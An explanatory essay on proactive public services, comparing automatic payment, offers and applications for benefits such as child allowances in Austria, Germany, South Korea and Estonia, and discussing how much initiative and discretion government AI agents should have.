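# How proactive government AI agents should be toward the citizens they serve

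## What a proactive public service is and what an AI agent adds

A proactive public service is one that the state starts itself, using data it already holds, before the person applies. For example, a tax office might pay child benefit when a birth appears in the civil register, or an authority might send people tax returns with the figures already filled in. For most services, the citizen still has to find out that a benefit exists and submit a form before the office begins its work.

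The idea of proactive public services dates back to at least 1974, when Brinckmann and colleagues argued that the consistent way to reduce the burden on citizens was for benefit offices to stop depending on applications (quoted in Scholta's 2024 inaugural lecture, *Who's first?*). A major reason to do so is non-take-up, where people entitled to a benefit do not receive it. Some have never heard of it, and others cannot get through the paperwork.

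### From a birth to a payment

The birth of a child is the standard example, and Austria, where parents have received family allowance without applying since May 2015, shows the mechanism clearly. Under the old arrangement, according to SCOOP4C's *Birth Registration and Family Allowance (ALF)*, parents had to visit six different agencies. (SCOOP4C was a European project on the principle that citizens should have to give the state their data only once.)

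Now the hospital reports the birth to the civil registry office, which enters the child's data and the parents' civil status in the Central Civil Status Register. This register interacts with the registers of citizenship and residence. The Interior Ministry, which keeps the Central Civil Status Register, forwards the birth data to the tax authority, as oesterreich.gv.at's *Checklist* for new parents explains. The social insurance agency passes the child's insurance number to the tax authority and sends the parents an insurance card. The tax authority then joins the records that different bodies hold about one person, which is called data linkage.

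The tax authority's software then checks the joined record against what SCOOP4C (2017) calls a "rule catalogue", a list of the conditions for the allowance. If the record meets them all, the parents get a letter and the money. If something is missing, the tax office asks them for it. They need to deal with the office only in that case, according to the Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Automatic Family Allowances without Application*.

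Designers of such services call the birth a life event and say the service has a trigger. The trigger is the arrival of a new record, which starts a check that somebody wrote in advance, so no one at the tax office has to notice the family or form an opinion about it. This simplicity also limits the method, because the trigger works only on events that some office records, and the rules can test only facts that a register holds in a definite form.

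This chain leaves out the application, the formal request that obliges an authority to decide and gives the person rights against it. Scholta points out that an application form both carries data and expresses a wish. Linked registers can supply the data but not the wish, so the state has to assume one. Estonia's legal definition makes this assumption explicit, describing proactive services as those the government provides on its own initiative, from data in state databases, in line with people's "presumed will" (Erlenheim, 2019, *Designing Proactive Public Services*). The presumption is very safe for child benefit, since few parents turn down money for a newborn. It is less safe for a service that some people would rather avoid, such as a visit from a social worker.

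Researchers call a service that leaves the citizen with nothing to do a no-stop shop. The name plays on the one-stop shop, a single counter or portal through which a citizen reaches many offices. An early use of the phrase is in the title of a 2010 German article by M. Brüggemeier on the road to a *No-Stop-Verwaltung* (no-stop administration). Scholta, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *From one-stop shop to no-stop shop*, developed the idea into a model with stages. An administration advances by asking for data on fewer forms and finally on none, by storing data jointly, and by moving from using data to answer requests to using it to start services. The paper applies the model to Austria, Estonia and an Australian state. Scholta, Halsbenning and Becker (2022), in *A public value based method to select services for a no-stop shop*, call the no-stop shop the most extreme form of proactivity.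 They acknowledge that clients may feel dictated to, since nobody asks for their consent.

### Five steps of initiative

Initiative refers to whether the citizen or the state's system starts a service. The most useful way to divide the range between a counter that waits for callers and a no-stop shop is by what happens if the citizen does nothing. Scholta uses this test to sort services into opt-in, opt-out and no choice. Adding the cases where the state only informs the citizen, or does not start at all, gives five steps. The state's response to a birth could be at any of them.

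1. *Answer when asked.* The authority waits for the parents. Norway pays ordinary child benefit for newborns automatically, but a parent with sole care of a child can get a higher rate and has to apply for it, according to the Norwegian government's *Child benefit*. A parent who does nothing gets only the ordinary rate.
2. *Notice.* The authority tells people that they may be entitled to something. In the Netherlands the SVB, the body that pays child benefit, writes to first-time parents within four weeks of the registration and explains how to claim, as SVB's *FAQs about claiming child benefit* sets out. Parents who put the letter in a drawer get nothing.
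3. *Offer.* The authority prepares a finished decision or form, which takes effect only when the person says yes. Portugal sends families a text message with a proposed amount to accept, and Estonia has parents log in and confirm.
4. *Action with a right to refuse.* The money comes unless the parents decline it. Payments of the Austrian kind belong here as long as parents can turn them down, and a right to opt out is among the design recommendations that Scholta, Halsbenning and Becker collect from earlier research.
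5. *Action regardless of consent.* The authority acts and the parents' wishes do not come into it. When a married woman gives birth in Norway, the authorities record her husband as the father automatically, as the Norwegian Tax Administration's *Children who are born in Norway* explains. If he is not the father, the couple can contact the welfare agency, Nav, to change the entry, but the entry does not wait for their agreement.

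One authority can provide the same benefit at different steps. Dutch parents who already receive child benefit do not have to apply again when they have another child. They get a letter after the child is registered, presumably because the SVB already has the family on file. So the step a service reaches depends partly on how much information the state already has about the person, and people with sparse records get the weaker forms of help.

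Initiative is different from automation, though the two are easily confused. Nav tells applicants that it decides some applications for child benefit, unemployment benefit and retirement pensions without any person taking part. Those decisions are fully automated, but the citizen still has to apply. An official who reads through a list of births and telephones the parents is being proactive with almost no automation.

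*Design Principles for Proactive Public Services* describes how the Dutch tax office fills in the yearly return, which citizens have to check and complete where necessary. A pre-filled return is an offer if it counts only once the taxpayer has confirmed it. If the law instead treats silence as acceptance, so that the return becomes final when the taxpayer lets a deadline pass, the state is taking action with a right to refuse, and an error in the figures stands unless the taxpayer catches it. The form and the figures could be exactly the same in both cases, so a citizen might not notice the difference.

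### What an agent adds

Everything described so far runs on fixed rules. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out actions, such as filing a form, rather than only answering questions. A chatbot that explains how to claim child benefit is not an agent in this sense, but a system that fetches the birth certificate and submits the claim is. In *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*, Parazzoli and Monge (August 2026) complain that people use the term for very different things, and propose some distinctions. One, based on ownership, is between agents run by the government (state-run agents) and software that citizens send to deal with the government for them (citizen-run agents). How proactive the state should be is mostly a question about state-run agents, though citizens with capable agents of their own may have less need for a proactive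 state.

They also make a distinction that matters more here, dividing an agent's autonomy into initiative, which is who starts, and discretion, which is how far the agent goes on its own judgment before it checks with a human. An agent can easily have one without the other. Austria's family allowance has initiative but practically no discretion, since the system starts by itself and then applies a list. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a government technology centre in Berlin, describes a hypothetical agent with a great deal of discretion but no initiative. After a citizen reports storm damage to a house, the agent works out which insurance claims, relief funds and inspections apply and sets them all in motion.

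For decades, governments have had automated systems that act before a citizen asks, but with no discretion. Parazzoli and Monge describe these as rule-based triggers hardcoded into administrative systems. They observe that most of the agents governments are now building still mainly wait for the citizen to ask. An agent that both starts on its own and uses judgment would be new.

One reason to want this is that triggers have limits. Scholta and Lindgren (2019), in *The Long and Winding Road of Digital Public Services*, concluded that proactive delivery suits only compulsory services with clear-cut eligibility criteria. Births can be more complicated. Ilves and colleagues give the example of a single mother who is not a citizen, gives birth outside her home jurisdiction, has no secure housing and needs urgent medical care. A service package built around "the birth of a child" fits her badly,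 so she has to find her own way between disconnected offices.

They argue that agents can work with material that rules handle badly, such as scanned documents, handwritten notes, free text in case files, and old databases that do not match. Sole carers, for example, can get a higher benefit, but sole care depends on how people live, and a register may show only that two adults share an address. An automatic trigger would have nothing definite to test. An agent could, in principle, read a case note from the maternity ward, judge that the mother is probably raising the child alone, write to her in her own language with a question or two, and file the claim. The agent would be using its judgment in place of a person's at every step, and it could be wrong at any of them. The note may be out of date, or the father may live there after all.

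The version of Parazzoli and Monge's essay on Apolitical, a platform for public servants, puts four questions about an agent of this sort.

If an AI agent claims a sole carer's benefit for a mother, the claim includes a statement about her household, and she may have to answer for that statement even though she never made it.

An office can easily correct an entry or stop next month's payment, but it is harder to reverse a payment that a family has already spent on rent.

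When a proactive agent files something wrong, it is unclear who is liable. With a paper form the answer is fairly clear, because the person who signed it vouched for it. With an agent, it could be the agency that runs it, the company that supplied the model, the official nominally in charge, or the mother who received the money. Ilves and colleagues ask a related question about when an agent's output becomes a legitimate public act. Interns and staffers have always drafted decisions for a responsible official to sign, but an agent working alone acts without that signature. Ilves and colleagues raise the idea of a power of attorney for agents but don't settle what it would allow.

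Citizens can use a right to refuse only if they know there is something to refuse, so it seems to matter whether they saw the office's message. Scholta, Halsbenning and Becker note that in a no-stop shop, the message announcing the result is the only information that passes between the office and the client. If that message is a letter sent to an old address, the office ends up acting regardless of consent, though nobody decided that it should.

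Simple triggers can cause trouble even when they involve no discretion. Parazzoli and Monge argue in a footnote that a loop that runs on the state's side is a continuous assessment of the citizen. An office that waits for applications checks only the people who apply, but one that wants to find everyone entitled has to check everyone who might be, including the many who turn out not to qualify and never learn that they were checked. For a birth the intrusion is mild, since the event happens once and the state records it anyway. It is greater for a benefit that depends on income, health or who lives with whom, because the check has to run again whenever those things change. The same check can also count against people. A 2026 bill before the German Bundestag to pay child benefit without an application presents the exchange of data as a way to prevent unjustified payments too.

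### Three positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the state should do. Some want it to deliver whatever its data show a person is owed, without being asked, and let those who object refuse. Others want it to prepare everything and make an offer, but go no further until the person accepts. Still others want it to wait for a request, because they think the request is what entitles the state to look into a citizen's affairs.

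They part on these questions:

- Does acting without an application reach the people whom letters and offers miss, or does it mostly save effort for people whose records are already in good order?
- When the data are wrong, who bears the cost, and who has to notice the error?
- Will data that offices joined in order to help people later serve to police them?
- How often, and how cleverly, may the state approach someone before outreach becomes pressure?
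- What counts as consent, and can silence ever count?
- Are AI agents reliable enough to start things on their own judgment, and for which kinds of action?

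## The case for acting without being asked

People who want the state to act first usually start from the idea that a benefit is a right. Parliament has already decided who gets child benefit and how much, so once a parent qualifies, the office owes the money even if nobody has applied. German child benefit works this way. In its bill to pay the benefit without an application, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026), the German government explains that the entitlement normally arises at birth and does not depend on an application, which only starts the procedure.

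On this view, the state owes a parent the money even if the parent never applies for it. A private debtor who knew the amount and the creditor's bank account would still have to pay without an invoice. The state also doesn't wait for employees to apply before it collects income tax, since employers withhold the tax from their wages.

The comparison with a debtor works only if the state knows what it owes and to whom, and when a child is born it mostly does. A parent who copies a child's name, date of birth and address onto a claim form is giving the government information that a public office already has. Filling in the form takes time and adds little except a signature, which hardly any new parent would refuse to give.

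Supporters of acting without being asked argue that application forms often put off the people a benefit is meant for, not just those who could do without the money. Making a claim takes information, time and some confidence with officials, and people who are ill, poor or isolated tend to have less of all three. Defenders of applications reply that applying also protects a person's choice and privacy, but people can't choose whether to claim a benefit they don't know exists.

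### South Korea turns against the application

In August 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, called the country's application-based welfare system "extremely cruel", according to Asia Business Daily's *Ending "Welfare You Can't Receive If You Don't Know About It"*. Lee said that people who do not apply get no support, and that some die because they cannot get help. He ordered a review of how the state could pay benefits automatically.

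South Korea's central government supports 367 welfare allowances and services, and local governments bring the total to more than 5,300. Most of them require an application. An applicant for basic living support has to submit a family relationship certificate, a lease and proof of assets, and officials then check their income and bank accounts. An old person living alone may not know which schemes to ask about. Someone who does know may still not apply, because they are ashamed of having to prove they are poor or because years of isolation have left them without the energy.

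In April 2026, So Byung-hoon, who chairs the National Assembly's health and welfare committee, introduced three bills to let authorities pay benefits without a formal application. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. So Byung-hoon Proposes Three Bills to Eliminate Social Security Blind Spots* (2026) describes one that would automatically pay the disability pension to people who already receive livelihood or medical benefits. This bill illustrates the argument about facts well, because an office has presumably already examined these people's means.

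The government's own package followed on 12 May 2026, after several deaths in households caring for children or elderly relatives, including a family in Ulju County. According to Asia Business Daily's *No Need to Apply... "Lee Jaemyung-Style Proactive Welfare" Takes Care of You*, parents would receive the child allowance, the parental benefit and a voucher for newborns automatically once they register a birth. For the basic pension and the disability pension, information the government already holds would count as an application, and officials would then check whether the person qualifies. Legally there would still be an application, probably because so many other rules depend on one.

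The package goes further for households in crisis. Officials can currently apply on someone's behalf without consent only in exceptional cases, such as when the person is mentally incapacitated. If someone in serious trouble refuses help for no clear reason, officials often can do nothing more. The package would let them apply without consent, and provide the help immediately, for any household in urgent need that includes a minor or a person with a developmental disability.

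The argument from rights does not by itself justify overriding a refusal, since people can normally decline what they are owed. A better justification is that an adult's refusal can also affect a child, who depends on the household's income and cannot file a claim. Whether the law may override the adult on that ground is a separate question, but morally this seems the hardest case for anyone who thinks agents should always wait for consent.

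The package also changes the risks for officials. Officials may have to recover the money if they overpay a family, but may face no consequences if they do nothing for an eligible one. Under the plan, officials who apply for a household without its consent would not have to recover any overpayment, so the household would presumably keep the money and the state would bear the loss. Officials and local governments that apply proactively could also earn rewards. The rewards are more doubtful, since they give officials a reason to apply for families who would rather be left alone.

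The plan required amendments to six laws, and the National Assembly passed them all on 1 October 2026. In *아동수당·부모급여·첫만남이용권 자동 지급…공포 3개월 후 시행* (2026), 신 reports for the news agency Newspim that the amendments make payment of the three birth-related benefits and conversion to the basic and disability pensions automatic. They take effect three months after promulgation, so in January 2027 at the earliest. Two days after the vote, Lee said there was now a legal basis to stop people missing out because they had not applied (이데일리, *이 대통령 “아동수당·복지급여, 신청 안 해도 국가가 먼저 챙긴다”*, 2026).

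It makes sense to begin automatic payments with births. Asia Business Daily pointed out in 2025 that a fully automatic system would need open access to every citizen's income and assets, and would still miss people who look fine on paper but are in real trouble. An allowance for every newborn avoids both problems. Most of the benefits that Lee's remarks about people dying bring to mind are means-tested, so they would face both.

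### Austria after a decade

Austria's automatic family allowance, in use since 1 May 2015, shows how acting without being asked works in practice. When the civil registry office enters a birth in the Central Civil Status Register, the data pass to the tax office, which starts checking the family's entitlement without the parents doing anything. The scheme covers only children born in Austria, so it excludes parents who move there with a baby.

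The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance puts the number of families at about 80,000 a year and the time citizens save at 39,000 hours a year. That is a little under half an hour per family, a welcome but small saving for parents of a newborn. Lee's complaint was about people who get nothing, and the ministry's figures don't include how many Austrian families used to miss the allowance. Probably few did, since most parents know it exists.

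### Germany's two stages

Germany has now passed a similar but more cautious law. Since the start of 2024, the Familienkasse, the family benefits office of the Federal Employment Agency, has sent new parents a welcome letter with a QR code that opens a pre-filled application. This only offers them the benefit, since they must still submit the form. Under the new law, the office can start paying without the form. The benefit is 259 euros a month for each child, according to the Bundestag.

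The Federal Central Tax Office issues a tax identification number to every newborn and reports it to the Familienkasse. Software then checks whether the Familienkasse has all the relevant facts, including a bank account, and no doubts about the claim. If so, the Familienkasse pays. Otherwise the parents get the welcome letter, as before.

The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026), the employment agency's submission to parliament, explains why this will happen in two stages:

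- From March 2027 the procedure covers second and later children. The office has the family's data on file and pays whichever parent already receives the benefit.
- From November 2027 at the earliest it covers first children. For them the office has to fetch employment data from the pension insurer, and the two bodies still have to build the connection.

The German government expects the law to make about 40 percent of child benefit applications unnecessary, roughly 300,000 a year, which would save parents about 205,000 hours. The one-off cost is around 1.9 million euros, so even a modest gain for families would justify it. But the estimate assumes that practically all parents already apply. It puts applications at 99.6 percent of births and attributes the other 0.4 percent to child benefit under a different act. If that is true, the law saves parents time but doesn't bring the benefit to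 anyone new.

The Bundestag passed the law on 9 July 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved it on 25 September, as Reuters' *Weniger Bürokratie* (2026) reported. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Parents have a right to child benefit but not to receive it automatically, because the Familienkasse can choose whether to waive the application. If it sends a letter instead, it need not give reasons, and parents cannot appeal that choice. Someone who sees the benefit as a debt to parents would want the Familienkasse to have a duty to waive the application.

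The form also settled which parent gets the money, and somebody still has to decide that. For a first child, the office will choose the parent whose data are complete. If it has complete data for both, it will choose the mother, because mothers are the recipients in nearly 75 percent of cases. Officials do not have to find out what the parents want, though the parents can change the choice for the future without giving a reason.

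This hardly matters for most couples, but it could matter a lot to a mother who has just left the father. In the Bundestag finance committee's report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses* (2026), the governing parties say they expect the office to check current residence data for signs of a separation. Removing a form that seems trivial can also remove a question whose importance nobody had noticed.

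### Parents without a job

Automatic payment for a first child has extra conditions. The child must live in Germany with at least one parent, and at least one parent must work there (Hesse 2026, *Bundesrat beschließt antragsloses Kindergeld ab 2027*). These conditions exist because of European Union rules for families who live or work across borders. If a parent works in another member state, that state may have to pay first, and Germany then owes only the difference or nothing. When a parent works in Germany, the office can presume that no other country has to pay first.

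The children's charity Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk objected to this in its *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf des Bundesministeriums für Finanzen* (June 2026). It argued that parents without a job would still have to apply, although they would gain most from not having to. They may also wait longer for money that they need sooner than other families do. The charity saw no reason why checking that both parents receive basic income support should take more work than checking that one has a job, and it asked whether the rule indirectly discriminates against poor children.

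The government replies that automatic payment in every case would lead to unjustified payments, and that the office could not count on recovering all of the money. In committee, the governing parties defended the job condition on the same ground and said they had to consider taxpayers' interests. The opposition AfD said that unjustified child benefit came to more than 300 million euros for 2024. Whatever the true amount, those payments were made under a system where every family had to apply, so the form is evidently not much of a safeguard by itself.

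The government has a good reason to worry about cross-border claims, but it has given a much weaker reason for accepting only a job as evidence that there isn't one. Another country is probably seldom responsible for paying a family in which both parents live on German basic income support, and the job centre has a file on that family. During the committee stage, parliament even amended the bill so that the Familienkasse can fetch bank details from job centres. In *Entschließungsantrag*, a resolution from the Greens, Heuberger, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked the government to explain why checking benefits should be harder than checking employment.

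The charity wants more automatic payment, so its objection weakens only the claim that the application alone filters out people who need help, not the case for acting first. Registers filter people out too, and in the German case parents without work still have to fill in the form.

### What the position has to show

The official figures from Austria and Germany measure hours, which don't make the argument urgent. The case for acting without being asked depends on evidence that automatic payment gets money to people who would otherwise have received none, and that letters and offers would not have reached them just as well. Testing this requires trials that compare the methods. Korea's plan for pensions is more promising in this respect than any scheme for newborns, because many of those who might qualify are old, poor or disabled.

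It also has to settle who pays when the state makes a mistake. In Germany the parent does, because the Familienkasse has to reclaim money it paid by mistake, even though the family never asked for it. From the second month, a parent who should have noticed the error could in some cases be accused of tax evasion. That fits badly with the idea of the state as a debtor settling its accounts, and the Korean relief from recovery fits much better. How much this matters depends on how often automatic payments are wrong. Germany may be able to find out, because the law leaves room for the Familienkasse to ask a sample of families to apply anyway, to check whether automatic payment would have gone wrong.

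AI agents make the burden of proof heavier. The German software pays only where there is no doubt, and sends everyone else a letter. An agent would be most useful to the people who get the letter, such as recent arrivals or parents who have just separated. But the state holds only some of the facts about them, so the agent would have to infer the rest. Heuberger and colleagues propose automating only decisions in the citizen's favour, and leaving refusals, recoveries and doubtful cases to a human. Under that rule, an agent could gather the evidence in a doubtful case, but a person would still decide it.

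## The case for an offer the citizen must accept

When Germany's family benefits office pays for a first child without an application, it has to guess which parent should get the money, though either parent could tell it in seconds. People who favour an offer point to cases like this. They want the state to find the family, gather the records, work out the amount and prepare the payment, but to pay only once a parent accepts.

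Some benefits depend on choices that citizens haven't made yet, such as when a mother will go back to work. Better registers would therefore weaken only part of this argument, even if the state one day held every address and bank account it needs. *Proactive Public Services* (McBride, Lume and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by academics and staff of the software company Nortal, puts parental benefits in a middle category for this reason. The state works out in advance who is eligible, and people can accept, amend or decline the result.

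According to the OECD's *Having a child life-event service*, Estonian officials redesigning the services around a birth planned to cut a family's dealings with the state from ten to four: registering the pregnancy, accepting paternity, approving benefits and leave, and naming the child. All four require a person to state or decide something, so better data could not remove them.

Requiring the citizen's acceptance also changes who is responsible for what a claim says. If an AI agent drafts a sole carer's claim from a maternity ward's note and shows it to the mother before submitting it, she can correct what it says about her household, and she becomes responsible for the statement if she confirms it. This step matters more when the agent has to infer more.

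### How Estonia makes the offer

Estonia's Social Insurance Board has offered family benefits this way since 14 October 2019. The Board describes the procedure in OECD's *Pro-active Family Benefits*:

1. Every night its system queries the population register for new births and gets the names of the child and the parents.
2. The system fetches the parents' income and employment data from the Tax and Customs Board, and further data from other registers.
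3. It works out what the family is due and emails the parents a message that congratulates them on the baby by name and asks them to log in.
4. In the Board's portal the parents see the prepared offer. They can change the bank account, for example, or leave a benefit to the other parent.
5. They confirm. The login has already identified them, so the Board counts this as a signature.

The third step is the hardest to build. Nortal, which built the system, reports in *Estonia moves towards a seamless society with proactive public services* that it checks more than 80 conditions and that parents can see how it reached each sum. The Board considers the fourth step essential because, although the Board can make the first move, only the parents know what is best for their family.

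The Board estimated that one application used to take officials and parents about two hours in total. A parent now needs about 30 seconds, but that figure excludes officials' time, so the comparison somewhat overstates the saving. Nortal puts the old processing time at up to 65 minutes per application, and reports 91 percent customer satisfaction and 88 percent fewer direct contacts between officials and customers each month. Both organisations were describing their own work, but the saving is plausible because parents had previously filled in 30 percent of applications incorrectly and had to send more information.

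Neither the Board nor Nortal gives the share of parents who accept, how long they take, or who never answers. On this, the Board reports only that one parent confirmed the first offer so quickly that the staff suspected a malfunction. The missing data would show whether an offer works as well as a payment, so Estonia's experience is much stronger evidence that offers save time than that they reach everyone.

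Portugal offers its family allowance by text message, which may be harder to overlook than an email but leaves less room to explain how the state calculated the amount or to ask which parent should receive it.

### An offer the parents could not correct

It matters a lot whether people can change what the state has prepared. *Toetuste määramine lasterikastele peredele* (2024), a letter to the Board from Estonia's Chancellor of Justice (Õiguskantsler), addresses a complaint from a married couple who had just had their third child. The mother received the allowance for their first child and the father the allowance for the second, which the law permits.

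The father asked the Board when the allowance for large families would begin, and the next day the Board sent both parents an offer that left it out. The software assigned each child to the parent who received that child's allowance, so the new baby counted as a second child for either parent. The parents had told the Board that they were raising all three children together, but the portal did not let them apply as a family with three children.

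The Board told the parents that one of them had to receive all the benefits. The father gave up his allowance, but the Board then refused to backdate the large-family allowance to the birth. That allowance was worth 450 euros a month in 2024. The Board's website advised couples to make the switch before the third child arrived, and the Board defended its practice as part of offering benefits proactively. The Chancellor found no legal basis for the practice and asked the Board to change it and to pay this family from the birth.

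This case supports the argument about knowledge, because the parents knew something that the state's software could not work out. It also exposes a weakness in the Estonian design, which lets parents correct only what the designers have left open to correction. A person who can only accept or reject a wrong figure will probably accept it. The father objected because he already knew about the large-family allowance. A parent who didn't know about it would have confirmed the smaller sum and appeared to agree to the error.

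An AI agent might do better here, since it could understand the father's email. It would also need the authority to change the calculation, or an official to pass the case to.

A second difficulty is that more than one person in a family can accept an offer. Estonian law used to let separated parents take turns receiving the child allowance only if the parent who was receiving it agreed, so that parent could block the other. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that requirement for children who live about equally with both parents, according to the amendment notes to Riigi Teataja's *Perehüvitiste seadus* (2016), the Family Benefits Act. The Act now requires the Board to notify the parent who did not apply when it awards a benefit, which at least gives that parent a chance to object.

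### Presumed will

Estonia's legal definition of a proactive service is based on people's presumed will and covers more than offers. Under the 2017 regulation, authorities provide such services "automatically or with the consent of a person", according to the official translation, Riigi Teataja's *Principles for Managing Services and Governing Information* (2017). The government amended the regulation in 2021 and 2022, but kept both that wording and the presumed will, as shown in the economics ministry's guidance for public bodies, Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeerium's *Juhised määruse „Teenuste korraldamise ja teabehalduse alused“ rakendajatele* (2023).

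The ministry interprets presumed will broadly, assuming that people want any benefit the law gives them and want to fulfil any duty it puts on them. Its examples of automatic services include health insurance for a newborn, a place on the mother's family doctor's list, and an allowance for pensioners who live alone. Its examples of services for which the authority asks for confirmation are family benefits and the tax return, which a person reviews and approves with one click.

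For benefits, the presumption replaces a choice that belongs to the person. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice (Õiguskantsler) notes that a right to a benefit includes the right to decide whether to use it, and that Estonians can give up a benefit in writing. An offer returns this choice to the person almost at once, while an automatic payment leaves the presumption in place until somebody objects. For duties, the presumption is close to a fiction. A conscript has to serve whether or not he wants to, so presuming that he wants to adds nothing to the state's authority over him.

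The state portal, eesti.ee, groups services by life event and includes duties as well as benefits. People visited these groups, including those for businesses, more than 478,000 times in 2025, according to *Proactive government services* by RIA, the authority that runs the portal. The pension service had 179,362 visits and the marriage service 88,687. The service for fulfilling the defence obligation came third among life events with 32,315, ahead of having a baby with 18,352. RIA plans to add a service for probation and prison sentences.

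These are counts of visits, so they don't show how many people used the portal or finished what they came to do. Parents can also confirm their benefits on the Board's own site, so the figure for having a baby doesn't show how many accepted the offer. RIA calls all of these services proactive, though many of them still require the person to go to the portal and look.

The portal has a stricter rule on consent than the Board. RIA offers personalised versions of the services for marriage, divorce, military service, bereavement and settling in Estonia only to people who agree to them. For instance, someone changing their surname on marriage sees the progress of their new identity document only if they have allowed the portal to follow it. With military service, this consent covers only the use of data, so a person who refuses the personalised page still has to serve.

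### Parents who never open the message

Supporters of automatic payment object that an offer fails those who most need the state to act first. Someone who was too overwhelmed, ill or wary of officials to apply may not open an email from the same office either.

Estonia's figures make this a serious worry. The Board found that 97 percent of parents already applied before 2019. The offer spared them a form, but only the remaining 3 percent could gain money from it, and they are probably the least likely to respond. A leaflet from the Tallinn hospital ITK (2020) tells parents that, to be notified, they must check that the Board's portal has their correct email address. A parent whose address is missing therefore has to log in and add it before the Board can email the invitation, which itself asks the parent to log in. Under the Family Benefits Act, the other ways to deliver the notice are through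 an information system that requires identification or at the Board itself.

Parents who miss the message for a few weeks lose no money, because the Board pays from the birth if they apply within six months. After that, it backdates payments by at most six months, so parents who wait a full year to claim the allowance for a first child, at 80 euros a month, lose about 480 euros.

Estonian law has a partial answer. The Board can award family allowances without an application if it has all the data it needs and neither parent objects within 14 days. This exception covers the allowances, which have fixed rates, but not the parental benefit, where parents have more to decide. That distinction seems sensible, but it somewhat weakens the case for requiring acceptance, since Estonia treats silence as a yes for the simplest benefits. Parents may not expect this, because the hospital website keskhaigla.ee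 tells them they must confirm the offer.

Some families still have to reply when the government pays first. Even Austria pays only about two-thirds of families without contacting them, according to finance ministry figures that McBride and colleagues reproduce, and has to ask the rest for missing information. Families with incomplete records have to reply under both systems, so the two positions differ mainly over families whose records are complete.

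### The search that comes before the offer

People who want the state to wait for a request raise the opposite objection. Estonia looks up parents' income, work and family status before it makes them an offer, and they cannot decline that search even if they decline the money. Nortal reports that the system automatically checks 99.99 percent of registered births.

The Board replies that it consulted the same registers before, but during office hours. That is a good answer for this benefit, because if 97 percent of parents would have applied and triggered the same checks themselves, the nightly search adds checks on only about three families in a hundred. The answer would be much weaker for a benefit that few people qualify for.

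The case would be weaker still for an AI agent that reads documents. To prepare the sole carer's claim, the agent has to read the note from the maternity ward before the mother knows it is considering her case. She can delete the sentence about her household from the draft, but the agent will already have read the note.

Asking for consent before the search, as the portal does, would answer this objection but bring back the previous one, since a parent who ignores an offer would presumably also ignore a request for permission to prepare it. Estonia has instead relied on letting people see afterwards who used their data, which McBride and colleagues describe as an existing safeguard and a source of trust.

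The safeguard has large gaps. Davel's (2020) master's thesis in law, *Proaktiivsete teenuste andmetöötluse kodanikule nähtavamaks muutmine*, concluded that proactive services conflict with the transparency principle in EU data protection law when they are based on presumed will. The government has since acknowledged part of the practical problem. Its memorandum on a bill from July 2026, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas and colleagues, 2026), says that people have no easy way to see who used their data and why. Estonia has a tool for this, the data tracker, but joining it is voluntary and only a small share of state databases have done so. The bill would make joining compulsory, with exceptions that authorities would have to justify.

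## The case for waiting until the citizen asks

People who want the state to wait would rather it did not look at their records until they asked. Being able to find out afterwards who looked, as Estonians sometimes can, does not satisfy them. Some defend the application itself and want offices to make it easier. Others would let an agent run by the citizen find the benefit and fill in the form, so the office would still deal only with people who had applied.

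### What an application does

After South Korea's president attacked the requirement that citizens apply for benefits, Hyon Joo Lee, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs (KIHASA), defended it in *Application-Requirementism* (2026). Lee argues that it makes offices easier to hold to account. Once a form is in, anyone can check whether the office acted on it, and it is easier to work out who was responsible for a delay or a wrong payment. A family that files in March and hears nothing by June can cite its filing date when it complains, but a family that an automatic system overlooks may never learn that the system should have found it.

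This is a good reason to keep accepting applications, but a weak reason for the government to wait for one before acting. Under Germany's new law, for instance, a family that the software misses can still apply.

Lee also argues that applying for a benefit teaches people what it is for and lets them take part in public administration. The evidence for this is thin. Lee cites a study in which richer families spent more on childcare centres after South Korea made childcare free for everyone, and suggests that people misuse benefits whose purpose they don't understand. But that reform changed who qualified, so the study isn't evidence of what people learn by applying. Lee's evidence on participation is a master's thesis based on interviews with 14 Swedish jobseekers, and the thesis is more about automated decisions than about the lack of an application. Lee acknowledges that few studies have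 looked at the drawbacks of automatic payment.

The argument that registers are incomplete and out of date is much stronger. South Korea's administrative data leave out some shareholdings, untaxed income and people's capacity for work, and most of what they do include describes the past. In 2020 the government paid emergency relief to everyone, partly because its data could not identify the people who needed it. A government relying on last year's income would miss a shopkeeper whose business failed last month and might pay one who had a bad year but has since recovered.

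The president had suggested paying everyone and asking those who did not need the money to return it. Lee objects that, for means-tested benefits, paying first and settling later makes recipients answer for the state's errors. The objection is sound, but it applies only to recovering the money. If the state wrote off its mistaken payments, as the Korean package proposed for some households in crisis, taxpayers would bear the cost instead.

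Lee still wants the state to simplify forms and give people more help in filing them. If the government does remove applications, Lee would start with universal benefits and leave means-tested cash until last. The National Assembly moved faster than that in October, when it included the basic and disability pensions, which are both means-tested.

### Strict rules or difficult forms

Lee doubts that the application causes much non-take-up. In a South Korean survey of people below the poverty line who did not receive basic living support, the most common reason for not applying, at 19.3 percent, was that they thought the criteria were too strict for them to qualify. Only 1.9 percent did not know about the programme, and 1.3 percent cited a complex and burdensome procedure.

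These figures support Lee's conclusion less than they seem to. The three answers add up to 22.5 percent, and Lee does not report the other reasons, some of which may involve applying. Shame about proving one's poverty, for instance, would be a problem with the application process, though not with the length of the form.

The 19.3 percent figure is also based on people's own belief that they were ineligible, since no office had assessed them. Some were probably right, and automatic payment would have brought them nothing. Others were probably wrong, and the need to apply kept them from getting the money, because the office never checked their eligibility. To separate the two groups, researchers would have to check the people who gave that answer against the eligibility rules.

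The same problem affects an OECD survey that Lee cites. Among people who doubted they could get public benefits when they needed them, an average of 57.6 percent named uncertainty about eligibility as a barrier, as did 74 percent in South Korea. Complicated rules cause that uncertainty, but a letter telling people they qualify would end it.

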